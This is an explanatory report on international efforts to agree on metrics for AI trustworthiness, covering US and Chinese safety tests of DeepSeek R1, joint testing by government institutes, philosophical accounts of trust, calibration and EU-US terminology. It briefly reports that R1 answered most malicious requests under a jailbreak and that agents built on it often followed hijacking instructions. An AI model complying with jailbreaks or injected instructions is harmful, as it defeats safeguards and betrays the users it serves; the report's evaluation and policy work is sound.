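# Building international agreement on how to measure the trustworthiness of AI systems

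## What trustworthiness metrics are and who is trying to agree on them

A trustworthiness metric is a rule for turning observations of an artificial intelligence (AI) system into a number or grade that bears on whether people should rely on it. Examples include the share of dangerous requests that a chatbot refuses and the difference between a hiring tool's error rates for men and for women. Companies, buyers and regulators already use such metrics, but each one usually comes from a single company or country. Since 2024, several groups of governments have tried to agree on metrics that would mean the same thing in different countries. They have made some progress on terminology and methods, but little on deciding what score is good enough.

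In 2025, testers in the United States and in China each examined the safety of R1, a language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, used a common jailbreak, a trick for getting a model to answer requests its developer trained it to refuse. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that R1 answered 94% of overtly malicious requests when the jailbreak was used, compared with 8% for the American models tested. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute, and the company Ant Group found that 6% of R1's reasoning involved sensitive categories, according to *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, an issue of ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI.

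The 94% and 6% figures can both be right, because the two teams measured different things. CAISI, the American team, attacked the model and then counted its answers to malicious requests. The Chinese team counted stretches of the reasoning that R1 writes out before it answers. The teams also tested slightly different models, as CAISI's figure is for R1-0528, a later version of R1.

The terms differ too. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", and it appears in the title of the Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), a national standard. The drafters used "security" in their own English title. Translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology chose "safety" because the text deals mainly with accidents and unforeseen problems and much less with deliberate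 sabotage. English-speaking officials could easily expect different contents depending on which title they know.

Laboratories can get different results even when they use the same terms, model and questions. In late 2024, government institutes in the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore tested Llama-3.1 405B, an openly available model, on a set of school mathematics problems called GSM8K. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), the group of government testers behind the trial, reported that the model scored 96.4% in the American test and 89.9% in the Singaporean one. The teams exchanged code and logs and found two causes: differences in how each laboratory's software extracted the final answer from the model's text, and in how much text the model was allowed to write. Singapore's score then rose to 96.2%, and the spread across the three countries shrank from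 6.5 points to 1.6. Laboratories have more room to differ on safety tests, because these usually require someone to judge whether a reply is harmful, whereas a mathematics problem has one right answer.

NIST's comparison of R1's 94% with the American models' 8% ranks the models but does not include a pass mark. The Chinese standard sets one, requiring at least 90% of the content sampled from a model to be free of 31 listed risks. A model would therefore pass if one in twelve of its sampled answers contained a listed risk.

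The R1 case also shows the difference between a model and a system. R1 is a model, a trained program that takes in text and produces text. The DeepSeek app on someone's phone is a system, which is the model plus the instructions, filters and tools the company has put around it. The two can behave differently, so a score for one is weak evidence about the other. China's standard as a whole governs services, but its 90% rule applies to the model's output before any further processing, so a service with good filters may be safer than its score. CAISI tested models directly and also built agents on them, which are systems in which a model acts through software tools. Agents running on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as those running on leading American models to follow malicious instructions meant to pull them off their task. Government testers agree that systems need evaluating as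 well as models, but *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, a summary of their talks by Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), lists how to do it as an open question.

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, such as GSM8K or a list of malicious requests. The metric is the rule that produces the score, here the percentage of those requests that the model answers. A construct is an abstract property that testers can't observe directly and must infer from items they can mark. Both teams wanted to measure a construct, something like how readily R1 produces harmful material. A threshold is the score at which somebody treats a system as good enough or too dangerous, such as the 90% in the Chinese standard.

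Even specialists don't agree on terminology. The group behind the 2024 trial is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) uses "evaluation" for a single set of tasks, but notes in a footnote that other people call this a "benchmark" and use "evaluation" for the whole exercise.

### Five levels of agreement

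When two governments say that they agree on how to measure trustworthy AI, they may mean any of five things.

| Level | A company could | A regulator could | A small state could |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary: the same words for the same properties | describe its product once for all markets | read a foreign test report without guessing what "safety" covers | borrow another country's legal definitions and know what they cover |
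| Test method: the same items, settings and scoring | build one test set-up and rehearse on it | repeat a foreign test at home | run a test that it lacked the staff to design |
| Test results: laboratories get the same score for the same model, within a known margin | quote one score everywhere | compare models that different countries tested | use a published foreign score as evidence |
| Thresholds: the same pass mark | design to a single target | act at the same point as its neighbours | hold a large supplier to a pass mark that others also enforce |
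| Acceptance: one country's test counts in another | test once and sell in every participating market | spend its staff on products that nobody has tested | decide on imports without a laboratory of its own |

These do not always depend on one another. A regulator can accept a foreign laboratory's score and apply its own pass mark, so acceptance does not require a common threshold. But a common threshold means little without a common method, because two countries could both demand 90% and be requiring very different things if each wrote its own questions. Matching results also do not show that a test is worth running. The three institutes in the 2024 trial chose GSM8K knowing that it was probably saturated, meaning that strong models all score near the top and the test no longer separates them. Their matching scores of around 96% were useful for checking the laboratories but of little use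 for assessing Llama.

On 9 November 2026, nine governments and nine companies signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which the Dutch government published. They committed to a common framework for evaluating the most capable models, with common standards and tools, and agreed to publish non-sensitive findings in a standardized format. These commitments cover evaluation methods and the format of results, but the declaration sets no threshold. It refers to safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities", so each country can keep its own. A government could recognize another country's standard, but the declaration doesn't require it to.

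### The bodies at work

Seven bodies or groups of bodies do most of the work, at different levels.

- The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network, for short) joins government testers from nine countries and the European Union. It works on test methods and test results.
- ISO and IEC, the two worldwide bodies for industrial standards, have a joint committee on AI that works on vocabulary and methods. They also publish the general standard for competent testing laboratories, which many industries rely on when one country accepts another's results.
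- The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, works mainly on vocabulary and on encouraging comparable reporting. The OECD's *International co-operation for trustworthy AI (Principle 2.5)* asks governments to promote global technical standards, and its rationale calls for shared metrics of such things as accuracy, fairness and robustness.
- NIST works on vocabulary and methods, and through CAISI it produces results. Its draft guide to automated benchmark tests is the main document on which the Network built its own guidance, so American methods have a head start there.
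- CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies, are writing technical standards to support the EU's AI Act. They deal with vocabulary and method, and with acceptance inside the EU: once the European Commission has cited such a standard, authorities in every member state presume that a product which meets it complies with the matching parts of the law.
- China's standards bodies, chiefly the cybersecurity committee TC260, work on vocabulary, method and thresholds for use within China. CAICT, which is a research institute, adds results by testing companies' models and issuing certificates.
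- The United Nations has so far worked mostly on vocabulary, through its telecommunications agency, the ITU. There is plenty left to do: ITU's *AI Standards for Global Impact* records no clear international consensus on how "AI agents" differ from "agentic AI".

The only entries on this list that cover thresholds or acceptance, the two levels that decide whether a product may be sold, apply within a single jurisdiction, either China or the EU. The bodies with the widest membership work on words and methods, and cover even those only partly. The Network's 2026 guidance leaves out adversarial tests of a model's safeguards and the interpretation of results, so nobody could have used it to reconcile the two figures for R1.

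### Why governments want common metrics, and why they resist them

The plainest motive for agreement is trade. A company that sells one chatbot in ten countries would rather test it once than ten times, and a small firm may not be able to afford ten tests. In *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, an opinion piece on the OECD's website, Lee Tiedrich (2026) argued that better evaluation could lower the cost of operating AI and widen access to it. Tiedrich also noted growing agreement on the need for better evaluation, even though the EU and China regulate AI in different ways and the United States and some other countries prefer other tools. Countries can therefore agree on how to measure AI systems even if their laws differ.

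Governments also want evidence they can compare. If each tester picks its own prompts and settings, a difference between two published scores may be due more to those choices than to the models. NIST has noted that CAISI's scores on one well-known programming benchmark tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in instructions, supporting software and how much text the model is allowed to produce.

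Many countries may be unable to get any evidence of whether an AI system is trustworthy, because testing a large model takes computing power, access to the model and specialists, and most states are short of all three. In September 2026, leaders and ministers from 21 countries, with the European Commission, asked governments to ensure that every region has access to trusted evaluation (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). They also asked UN members to consider a new international body that would set standards, verify compliance and convene states when AI capabilities cross agreed thresholds.

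Joining a common effort does not necessarily give a country control over it. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) classifies the role of every member institute in the Network's three published joint tests. The institutes that led each test also ran the models. Kenya, the only African member, moved from annotating answers to designing test tasks on fraud and phishing, but the paper reports no record of it running a model. The paper also notes that this division of work does not show whether Kenya could have repeated the test alone. Still, a government in Kenya's position has reason to worry about binding itself to a metric when others wrote the scoring rules and it cannot check the results.

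Large powers raise a different objection, that measurement is also a means of competition. When NIST published its DeepSeek evaluation, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented it as a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI" and tied setting standards to continued American leadership. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) describes CAISI's work in the Network as aimed at practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". A government that sees standards as a means of competition will welcome common metrics only if they are its own.

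Some metrics have a government's values built into the scoring. CAISI counted how often models repeated misleading narratives of the Chinese Communist Party, and marked DeepSeek down for doing so four times as often as the American models. China's standard is aimed mainly at services with "public opinion–shaping attributes", and calls for providers to bring answers closer to "mainstream perception". The same answers could raise a model's score on one measure and lower it on the other. Technical work on test settings can't resolve this conflict, so the two governments would have to leave such items out of any common metric.

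Differences between national laws also complicate testing on more ordinary matters, such as copyright. In a test that the Network's members ran in ten languages, one prompt meant to catch copyright violations involved T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. Canadian reviewers pointed out that the poem's copyright had already expired in Canada, so a model that helped with the request would be doing nothing wrong there (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*).

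The need to keep some tests secret also makes agreement harder. A test of whether a model can help with a biological weapon has to contain dangerous questions, and a published test can end up in the training data of later models and inflate their scores. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that Canada's institute has argued for being open about aims and methods while withholding the most sensitive test data. That seems sensible, but a country without access to the withheld data has to trust another country's results on the gravest risks.

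The United States and China, whose companies make most of the leading models, signed neither the September call nor the Paris Declaration. Britain, France and Japan signed only the Paris Declaration.

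## Deciding what trust in an AI system means

Trust is an attitude that a person takes towards someone or something, and trustworthiness is whatever makes that attitude well placed. Either can exist without the other. *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI* (Durán and Pozzi, 2025), a survey of the philosophical debate, mentions Zholia Alemi, who practised as a psychiatrist for over 20 years without any medical qualification. Alemi's patients very likely trusted their doctor, so a poll of them would have given Alemi a high score despite the fraud.

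A government that promises "trusted AI" could therefore improve the systems or improve people's opinion of them, and would need a different metric for each. It also has no agreed definition of trust to adopt, because philosophers have proposed many accounts and show no sign of converging, as Jones notes in *From Trust to Trustworthiness*. Still, the accounts are fairly precise, and each implies a different thing to measure.

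### What trust adds to reliance

Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) separates trust from reliance. People who rely on someone expect a certain behaviour, which may come from habit, fear or greed, whereas trust depends on the person's good will towards them and so makes betrayal possible. Immanuel Kant's neighbours, for example, relied on his habits, which were so regular that they served as a clock. If he had slept in one morning, the neighbours might have felt disappointed, but he would not have let them down.

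People can also keep relying on something they no longer trust. Baier's example is a local shop where someone has poisoned food on the shelves. Customers may have no choice but to keep buying there, and they count on security guards to scare off poisoners. The shop's sales might not fall at all, even though its customers have lost trust in it.

Baier added that trusting usually means letting another person look after something one cares about, with some freedom to decide how. That freedom has unstated limits. For example, a babysitter who repaints the nursery purple has acted in an untrustworthy way, even if they meant well.

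Later writers mostly kept Baier's distinction but disagreed about what trust involves besides reliance. Katherine Hawley, whose view appears in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, thought the extra element was a commitment and had nothing to do with motives. If a colleague always brings too much lunch and someone comes to depend on the leftovers, that person has no grounds for feeling betrayed when there are none, because the colleague never committed to providing lunch.

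Russell Hardin explained trust through self-interest instead. A garage that wants a customer to come back next year has its own reasons to fix the brakes properly. Hardin called this "encapsulated interest". In the definition quoted by InterPARES Trust, a research project on digital records, the trusted party values the relationship and so takes the other's interests into its own.

Jones objected that self-interest can make people act trustworthy for a time without making them trustworthy, and illustrated this with one of Hardin's own examples, from Dostoevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov*. A merchant called Trifonov and an army officer make money together out of army funds. When the officer's posting ends, Trifonov has nothing more to gain, so he keeps the money he borrowed and denies that the arrangement existed.

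Jones considers people trustworthy if they are competent in some area and treat the fact that someone is counting on them as a compelling reason to act. They may do so out of friendship, conscientiousness or some other motive. The definition always involves two people and an area, so a doctor may be trustworthy for a patient in matters of health but not in car repair. Jones contrasts this with a thinner idea, on which people are trustworthy if they will probably do what someone wants. The thinner idea leaves out the person who trusts and doesn't distinguish between people who act from fear, vanity or kindness.

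A test score for an AI system is thin in this way, because it shows how often the system behaved well but not why. That may be all a buyer needs if the system will be used in the same conditions as the test. The reasons matter when conditions change, as the officer found out with Trifonov.

Onora O'Neill has focused more on how people can place trust well than on what trust is. REF's *O'Neill 1*, a case study from Britain's assessment of university research, quotes a passage saying that people need some sense of others' "competence, honesty and reliability in the relevant matters" to place or refuse trust intelligently. More trust is therefore not an improvement in itself, because refusing it is sometimes the intelligent choice. O'Neill has also warned that ticking every prescribed box or excelling in a league table is not the best way to show trustworthiness. People need evidence that they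 can understand and judge. This creates a difficulty for anyone designing a metric, because people can easily turn published scores into a league table.

Management researchers have worked with a more practical model. In 1995 Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party because one expects it to do something important, whether or not one can monitor it. Liebherr, Enkel and colleagues (2024) summarize the model in *Dynamic Calibration of Trust and Trustworthiness in AI-Enabled Systems*. The truster judges the other party's ability, its benevolence (whether it means well by the truster) and its integrity (whether it sticks to acceptable principles). These judgments, along with the truster's general tendency to trust others, influence trust. Trust then leads people to take risks, and how much risk they take depends on how large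 they think it is.

### Trusting a machine

Most of these accounts mention motives, commitments or principles, and a machine may have none of them. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher on the expert group that wrote the European Commission's 2019 guidelines for trustworthy AI, called the guidelines' central idea "conceptual nonsense". Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues (2023), in *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI*, set the objection out as an argument before answering it:

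1. Something is trustworthy only if it has the right motives or good will towards the truster, or adheres to moral obligations.
2. AI systems lack motives, good will and moral obligations.
3. Therefore AI systems cannot be trustworthy.

If the argument works, neither "trustworthy" nor "untrustworthy" applies to AI systems, just as no colour applies to a number.

Durán and Pozzi report that Mark Ryan argued in 2020 that people can rely on AI systems but cannot trust them. Ryan sorted theories of trust into affective ones, which require good will, normative ones, which require moral responsibility, and rational ones, which require only a calculation that the other party will probably perform as expected. AI systems fail the affective and normative tests. They can pass the rational test, but so can ordinary objects such as lamps, and Ryan concluded that the rational theories describe reliance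 rather than trust. He therefore wanted to replace the term "trustworthy AI" with "reliable AI".

The wording can affect who is held responsible. Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist who also rejects the idea of trust in AI, argued that companies will try to escape liability by blaming their software's supposed autonomy. If a bank's lending system turns people down unfairly, calling the algorithm untrustworthy draws attention away from the bank.

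Freiman (2022), in *Making Sense of the Conceptual Nonsense 'Trustworthy AI'*, accepts much of this but thinks the campaign to change the vocabulary will fail. Lawmakers, investors and engineers already widely use the phrase, and most of them have no reason to follow a convention among philosophers. Freiman would rather ethicists studied distrust, which can show where power lies and whose interests a system neglects. These points are a prediction about language and advice about research, so they don't refute Ryan's argument.

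Zanotti and colleagues challenge the argument. They hold that trust in people and trust in AI are two notions with a common core, so a condition drawn from human relationships need not apply to machines. In both cases, the truster is vulnerable in a risky situation, and the trusted party must be reliable and meet a further requirement. For people, that requirement is something like a moral obligation, while for AI it is a set of ethically relevant features such as fairness, transparency and respect for users' autonomy.

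One example from Zanotti and colleagues is software that detects skin cancer. Such programs have matched or beaten doctors in tests, yet some perform much worse on dark skin. Ryan could answer that this is a failure of reliability, which the testers missed because they averaged over the wrong patients. That answer seems right for skin tone, but it works less well for the other problems that Zanotti and colleagues raise. For example, even if an opaque program were equally accurate for every patient, it could still be unclear who is responsible when it gives a wrong diagnosis.

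Durán and Pozzi describe four further ways to make room for trust in AI, and find a difficulty in each.

- Georg Starke and colleagues give AI a minimal form of agency. They compare it to the Berlin key, which its owner can't remove from the lock without locking the door, so that the key itself helps to keep the house secure. But agency of such a modest kind hardly seems able to carry responsibility.
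- Andrea Ferrario and colleagues say that trust begins when a user stops checking. A doctor who has seen enough good recommendations relies on the next one without looking for more evidence. It's unclear why unmonitored reliance should count as more than reliance.
- Philip Nickel says that doctors trust an AI system when they hand it some of their own authority to decide, and expect it to work as it should. The system's makers carry the moral obligation. That makes it hard to tell whether the doctor trusts the system or its makers.
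- Margit Sutrop says outright that only the people and institutions behind AI can receive trust. However, developers can't always foresee what a system that learns will do.

Ferrario's proposal is the easiest to turn into a metric, because a tester can count how often users check an answer. Nickel, Sutrop, Bryson and Ryan would all have testers look at the company as well as the program.

None of the four settles the dispute, but negotiators can probably leave it open. All sides want evidence of reliability, but they disagree about whether the rest of trustworthiness belongs to the system or to the people responsible for it. A definition that covers both would let each side keep its theory. The EU's AI Act manages with few mentions of trustworthiness. *Rethinking Trust in Responsible AI* (Tropmann-Frick, Gille and colleagues, 2025) found that the Act's binding articles mention it only in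 the statement of purpose and in a provision on voluntary codes.

### Trust as a contract

In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Alon Jacovi, Ana Marasović and colleagues avoid the problem of motives in another way, by tying trust to a contract, meaning a stated expectation about what a system will do. The contract might be that a translation program keeps medical terms accurate, or that a hiring tool treats equally qualified men and women the same. A system is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it can keep that contract. A user trusts the system with respect to the contract if the user believes the system will keep it and accepts the risk that it won't.

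The same system can then be trustworthy under one contract and not under another, so the question "Is this AI trustworthy?" is incomplete unless it specifies a contract. Testers can check whether a system keeps a contract without considering its intentions. Like Hawley's account, this one bases trust on commitment, whereas Baier's bases it on good will.

Jacovi and colleagues also distinguish warranted trust from unwarranted trust. Trust is warranted if the system's trustworthiness causes it. In principle, an experimenter can test this by making the system worse at keeping its contract and watching whether users' trust falls. If it doesn't fall, it came from something else, perhaps a polished interface or a famous brand. An ordinary survey can't separate the two cases because it covers only one version of the system.

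A contract covers only what somebody thought to write into it. In Baier's example, no sensible agreement would tell a babysitter not to paint the nursery purple, because normal people understand the limits of a task without a list. AI agents that act on a user's behalf need the same kind of discretion. And if developers write the terms, they can limit their promises to what they already know their systems do well.

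### What gets lost in the measuring

Each account of trust suggests something a tester could observe, but that observation would not capture everything the account means by trust. The table gives examples of possible measures.

| Account | What a tester could observe | What the measure misses |
|---|---|---|
| Good will (Baier) | how much people use a system, and whether they return after it fails | whether they trust it or have no alternative |
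| Encapsulated interest (Hardin) | whether the provider loses money when users come to harm | what the provider does once its interests change |
| Responsiveness (Jones) | whether a system takes more care when a user mentions that a lot depends on the answer | whether the user's dependence is the reason, or only the wording of the request |
| Well-placed trust (O'Neill) | accuracy, consistency, and how often a system admits that it doesn't know | whether ordinary people can understand the evidence |
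| Ability, benevolence, integrity (Mayer and colleagues) | task scores for ability, and adherence to published rules for integrity | most of benevolence |
| Contract (Jacovi and colleagues) | the share of cases in which a system keeps a stated promise | whatever nobody wrote down |

Benevolence is harder to measure than ability or integrity. Liebherr and colleagues explain that when researchers adapted the model of Mayer and colleagues to automated machinery, they replaced ability with performance, integrity with predictability and benevolence with intent. Testers can measure performance and predictability by running the machine many times, but any intent belongs to the people who built it.

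One substitute is to ask users whether a system seems to have their interests at heart. This measures an impression, which a designer can improve without changing anything else. Liebherr and colleagues report that apparent empathy matters to how people come to trust AI, and that users who don't understand how a system works often rely on emotional trust instead. A chatbot with a warm manner could score high on benevolence while giving bad advice.

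Another substitute is to examine the provider, for example by asking how it earns its money. A third is to look for cases where the provider's interests diverge from the user's. If a shopping assistant's owner earns commission on some products, testers could count how often it recommends those products when a cheaper one would do as well. This test comes closest to measuring what people mean by benevolence, but the Trifonov objection still applies, since a company that expects the test has an interest in passing it.

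Most of the work goes to the aspects of trustworthiness that are easy to measure. According to Tropmann-Frick and colleagues, computer scientists have concentrated on fairness, explainability, privacy and security, for which they have established measures. Few measures exist for whether a system supports meaningful human oversight, and a composite score built from the available ones would not show that gap.

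### The attitude, the system and the match

Trust involves a person and a system, so there are three things to measure: the person's attitude toward the system, the system's properties, and how well the attitude matches the properties.

Researchers measure people's trust in AI systems by asking them about it or by watching what they do. In *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a study by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, Nicole Gillespie and colleagues surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. Overall, 46% were willing to trust AI systems. The figure was 57% in emerging economies and 39% in advanced ones.

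Differences between the systems are unlikely to explain that gap, because people in rich and poor countries use many of the same chatbots. These tend to work best in English and other languages with a lot of written material online, which might be expected to produce the opposite gap. Differences in experience are a more likely cause. In *The Street-Level Epistemology of Trust*, Hardin argued that what people know limits their capacity to trust, and that bad early experiences can reduce it for a long time. Someone who mainly knows automation from being wrongly refused a benefit will answer a survey differently from someone whose phone now translates for them.

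A national trust figure is therefore poor evidence about AI systems. It is also a poor target, since a government could reach it with advertising. Baier observed that exploitation and conspiracy also thrive on trust, and that destroying trust is sometimes right. The figure is more useful as a warning of where people may accept bad advice.

Measuring the system requires deciding what it has to do. Liebherr and colleagues call a system trustworthy in a scenario when it satisfies the user's requirements for that scenario, and trustworthy overall when it does so in every scenario within the conditions its makers designed it for. No laboratory can test every scenario, so testers sample some and have to argue that these represent the rest. Whether a system counts as trustworthy also depends on what the user requires. A facial-recognition program that picked out criminals by the shape of their mouths,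 with a reported accuracy of 95%, might satisfy a careless police force. Durán and Pozzi use this case to show that accuracy isn't enough, because a judge who relied on the program would violate the defendant's rights.

In *Trust in Automation* (2004), John Lee and Katrina See described calibrated trust as a match between a person's trust in a machine and what the machine can do. Too much trust leads people to follow bad advice, and too little leads them to ignore good advice or waste time checking everything.

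Suppose a system advises on 100 yes-or-no decisions and is right in 80 of them. One user, Ana, accepts 76 of the 80 right answers and 14 of the 20 wrong ones, so she rejects right advice 5% of the time and accepts wrong advice 70% of the time. A second user, Ben, accepts 64 of the right answers and 16 of the wrong ones. A third, Chen, accepts everything.

| | Ana | Ben | Chen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice accepted overall | 90% | 80% | 100% |
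| Wrong advice accepted | 70% | 80% | 100% |
| Right advice rejected | 5% | 20% | 0% |
| Correct decisions out of 100 | 82 | 68 | 80 |

The last row follows because, in a yes-or-no decision, rejecting a wrong answer means choosing the right one. Ana gets 76 decisions right by accepting good advice and 6 more by rejecting bad advice.

A crude measure of calibration compares how often people accept advice with how often the system is right. Ben makes the worst decisions of the three, yet by this measure he is perfectly calibrated, at 80% for both, while Ana trusts too much. Ben accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate, so he would do better to accept everything, as Chen does. Lee and See used a separate term, resolution, for how finely trust follows differences in what a machine can do, and Ben's trust has none. A useful report would therefore give the error rates for both wrong advice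 accepted and right advice rejected, since the overall acceptance rate does not show them.

Even with both rates, a close match between trust and reliability doesn't show that a system is good. If a program is right half the time and its users know this and rely on it accordingly, their trust is well calibrated but the program is still bad. Governments would need to report calibration alongside a measure of how well the system performs.

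The match also changes with use. Liebherr and colleagues describe studies in which people reacted more strongly when a machine became less reliable than when it improved by a similar amount. In another study, false alarms damaged trust more than missed warnings did. Results from an experiment that lasts an afternoon may not apply to users who have had the system for a year, or who saw it fail badly last week.

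This makes calibration results harder to share between countries than results from a test of the system alone. Ana's 70% depends on both the system and her ability to spot a wrong answer. Specialists at a large hospital might catch mistakes that a nurse working alone in a rural clinic would miss using the same software. A country could use another's figure for how often the software is right if their patients are similar, but it would have to test its own nurses and doctors to find out whether they trust the software to the right degree.

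## Agreeing which qualities count and what the words mean

Negotiators can write a test without agreeing on what trust is, but they first have to decide which qualities of a system it should cover. Many governments and international bodies have published lists of these qualities, and the lists have a lot in common. RAi UK's *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a white paper from a British research programme and a European association, describes an emerging consensus on transparency, fairness, accountability, explainability, privacy, human oversight and robustness. It also reports that these terms have no universally accepted definitions, which makes consistent evaluation harder.

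### The official lists

The table compares six official efforts. NIST's framework is voluntary guidance for organisations that build or use AI. AI Verify is a testing toolkit that Singapore's government launched in 2022. China's row shows what a national working group on AI trustworthiness took on after it started in 2020. The information in that row comes from SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards.

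| Source | Qualities |
|---|---|
| NIST, AI Risk Management Framework (2023) | validity and reliability; safety; security and resilience; accountability and transparency; explainability and interpretability; privacy; fairness, including the management of harmful bias |
| European Commission's expert group (2019) | human oversight and users' freedom to decide for themselves; safety and technical robustness; privacy and sound management of data; transparency; fairness, including diversity and the avoidance of discrimination; the well-being of society and the environment; accountability |
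| OECD AI Principles (2019, revised 2024) | well-being, with growth that is inclusive and sustainable; respect for human rights and democracy, which covers privacy and fairness; transparency and explainability; robustness, security and safety; accountability |
| Singapore's AI Verify | transparency; explainability; repeatability; safety; security; robustness; fairness; data governance; accountability; human agency and oversight; inclusive growth and well-being |
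| ISO/IEC | a general definition, which leaves the qualities to depend on the case |
| Chinese working group (SESEC) | standards on robustness, privacy, dataset quality, ethics and risk; a research report on fairness |

Human oversight has its own heading in the European and Singaporean lists but not in NIST's or the OECD's. NIST also groups transparency with accountability, while the OECD groups it with explainability. If each body gave one grade per heading, the grades would therefore not be comparable.

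The European expert group also set the broader conditions that a trustworthy system should be lawful, ethical and robust. Lawfulness depends on where people use the system, so the same product could meet that condition in one country and fail it in another without behaving any differently.

A government may sign a list of qualities that its own agencies don't follow. CSET, a Georgetown University centre, found that the US Department of Energy and Department of Defense have AI ethics frameworks that "are not well aligned". A foreign negotiator who agrees on a term with one American agency may find that another uses it differently.

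The lists also change. In July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its framework. According to the online edition of NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), a revision is in progress. The entry on fairness and harmful bias seems most likely to change, since it overlaps most with what the White House wants removed.

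Even the name of the technology is changing in American documents. In November, NIST (2026) published a draft taxonomy of attacks on "Super Intelligence (SI)" systems. European officials who want to use the taxonomy will have to work out whether an SI system is the same as an AI system in their own law.

Researchers give some of the listed qualities far more attention than others. Toney-Wails, Curlee and Probasco (2024), in *Trust Issues*, searched the titles and abstracts of about 2.3 million AI papers for terms from NIST's framework. In 2021, 14,812 papers mentioned reliability and only 276 mentioned accountability, although accountability was one of the most frequent terms in the policy documents they examined. A regulator who wants a metric for every quality will have much less research to draw on for some of them.

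### What the ISO/IEC definition leaves open

ISO and IEC define trustworthiness as the "ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way". *Towards a holistic approach for AI trustworthiness assessment* (Mattioli, Sohier and colleagues, 2023) adopts this definition for safety-critical systems such as aircraft and medical devices. The definition is broad enough for almost any government to accept, because it does not specify whose expectations count or who verifies that they are met.

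A hospital might use software to decide which emergency patients a doctor should see first. The manager would expect shorter queues, the patients would expect it not to miss a heart attack, and the lawyers would expect a record of every decision. Software that shortens queues and records every decision could still miss heart attacks. Mattioli and colleagues mention AI scientists, safety engineers, auditors and end users as possible stakeholders, and acknowledge that the definition of trustworthiness depends on individual interpretation and preference.

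Expectations can also be too low, as when a police force is satisfied with a program for picking out criminals by their mouths. Expectations also differ between countries, so a mediocre system may meet them in one country while a better one falls short in another.

"Verifiable" is also a weak requirement, because it means only that somebody could check. A developer might regard its own internal tests as enough, while a regulator might insist on an independent laboratory. Two governments could therefore adopt the ISO/IEC definition word for word and still reject each other's evidence.

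The definition is more useful as a form for negotiators to fill in. They would have to write down who the stakeholders are, what they may reasonably expect, what evidence would show that the system meets those expectations, and who examines that evidence. The completed form would be similar to the contracts in the previous section.

Even then, the result isn't a measurement in the sense used by scientists who maintain units such as the kilogram. They compare a physical property with a reference quantity of the same kind, and trustworthiness has none. Mattioli and colleagues conclude that, strictly speaking, nobody can measure it. Testers can place its separate qualities on scales, but for some qualities, such as usability, this depends on human judgement.

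ISO and IEC have had more success in spreading their vocabulary. Europe's standards bodies adopted ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022) unchanged, and their rules require the national standards organisations of 34 countries, including Britain and Türkiye, to implement it. Companies in those countries therefore have one standard to consult for basic terms.

### The EU-US term list

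The EU and the United States tried to agree on definitions directly, through their Trade and Technology Council (TTC), a forum for ministers and officials. The *TTC Joint Roadmap on Evaluation and Measurement Tools for Trustworthy AI* (2022) sets out plans to develop a shared vocabulary, cooperate on standards and tools, and track AI risks. It also includes plans for a public online repository of metrics and methods for measuring trustworthiness.

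The EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council began with vocabulary. Experts from both sides chose terms by asking whether each was essential to understanding a risk-based approach to AI, and whether defining it would help the EU and the United States cooperate. They gathered existing definitions from official documents, standards and research, and compared the European and American versions. They then picked one, combined the two or wrote their own. The first edition of the Council's *EU-U.S. Terminology and Taxonomy for Artificial Intelligence*, published in May 2023, contains 65 terms.

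The experts set aside another 41 terms as "pending" because legislators or other institutions were still working on them. These included "artificial intelligence", "risk" and "harm". The two sides had agreed on a definition of "chatbot" but not yet on one of AI. The roadmap had given nine examples of key terms that needed interoperable definitions. The first edition defined five of them (trustworthy AI, bias, robustness, safety and security) but not the other four (risk, harm, risk threshold and interpretability).

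The caution made sense while the EU was still negotiating its AI Act, since a joint definition could have contradicted the law a few months later. But it meant the experts could agree most easily on words with no legal consequences. They said they were not trying to harmonise the two legal systems completely.

In late 2023 the EU and the United States invited comments for four weeks and received 34 contributions. The second edition of the EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council's *EU-U.S. Terminology and Taxonomy for Artificial Intelligence* followed in April 2024, with 13 new terms and 24 amended ones. It included a definition of "AI system" taken from the OECD, but still did not define risk or harm.

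Nobody had commented on 24 of the original 65 terms, and the experts took this as evidence of an emerging consensus. That seems optimistic, because commenters had only four weeks and may have skipped a term for lack of time or interest rather than because they agreed with it.

Some of the changes made the definitions less useful to testers. The first edition explained accuracy informally as the fraction of predictions a model gets right, which is already a simple metric. The second edition dropped this and kept a more general explanation about closeness to true values. The experts also added that trustworthy AI is "based on respect for human rights and democratic values". This reflects what the EU and the United States said they had in common, but it would make the definition harder for China to adopt.

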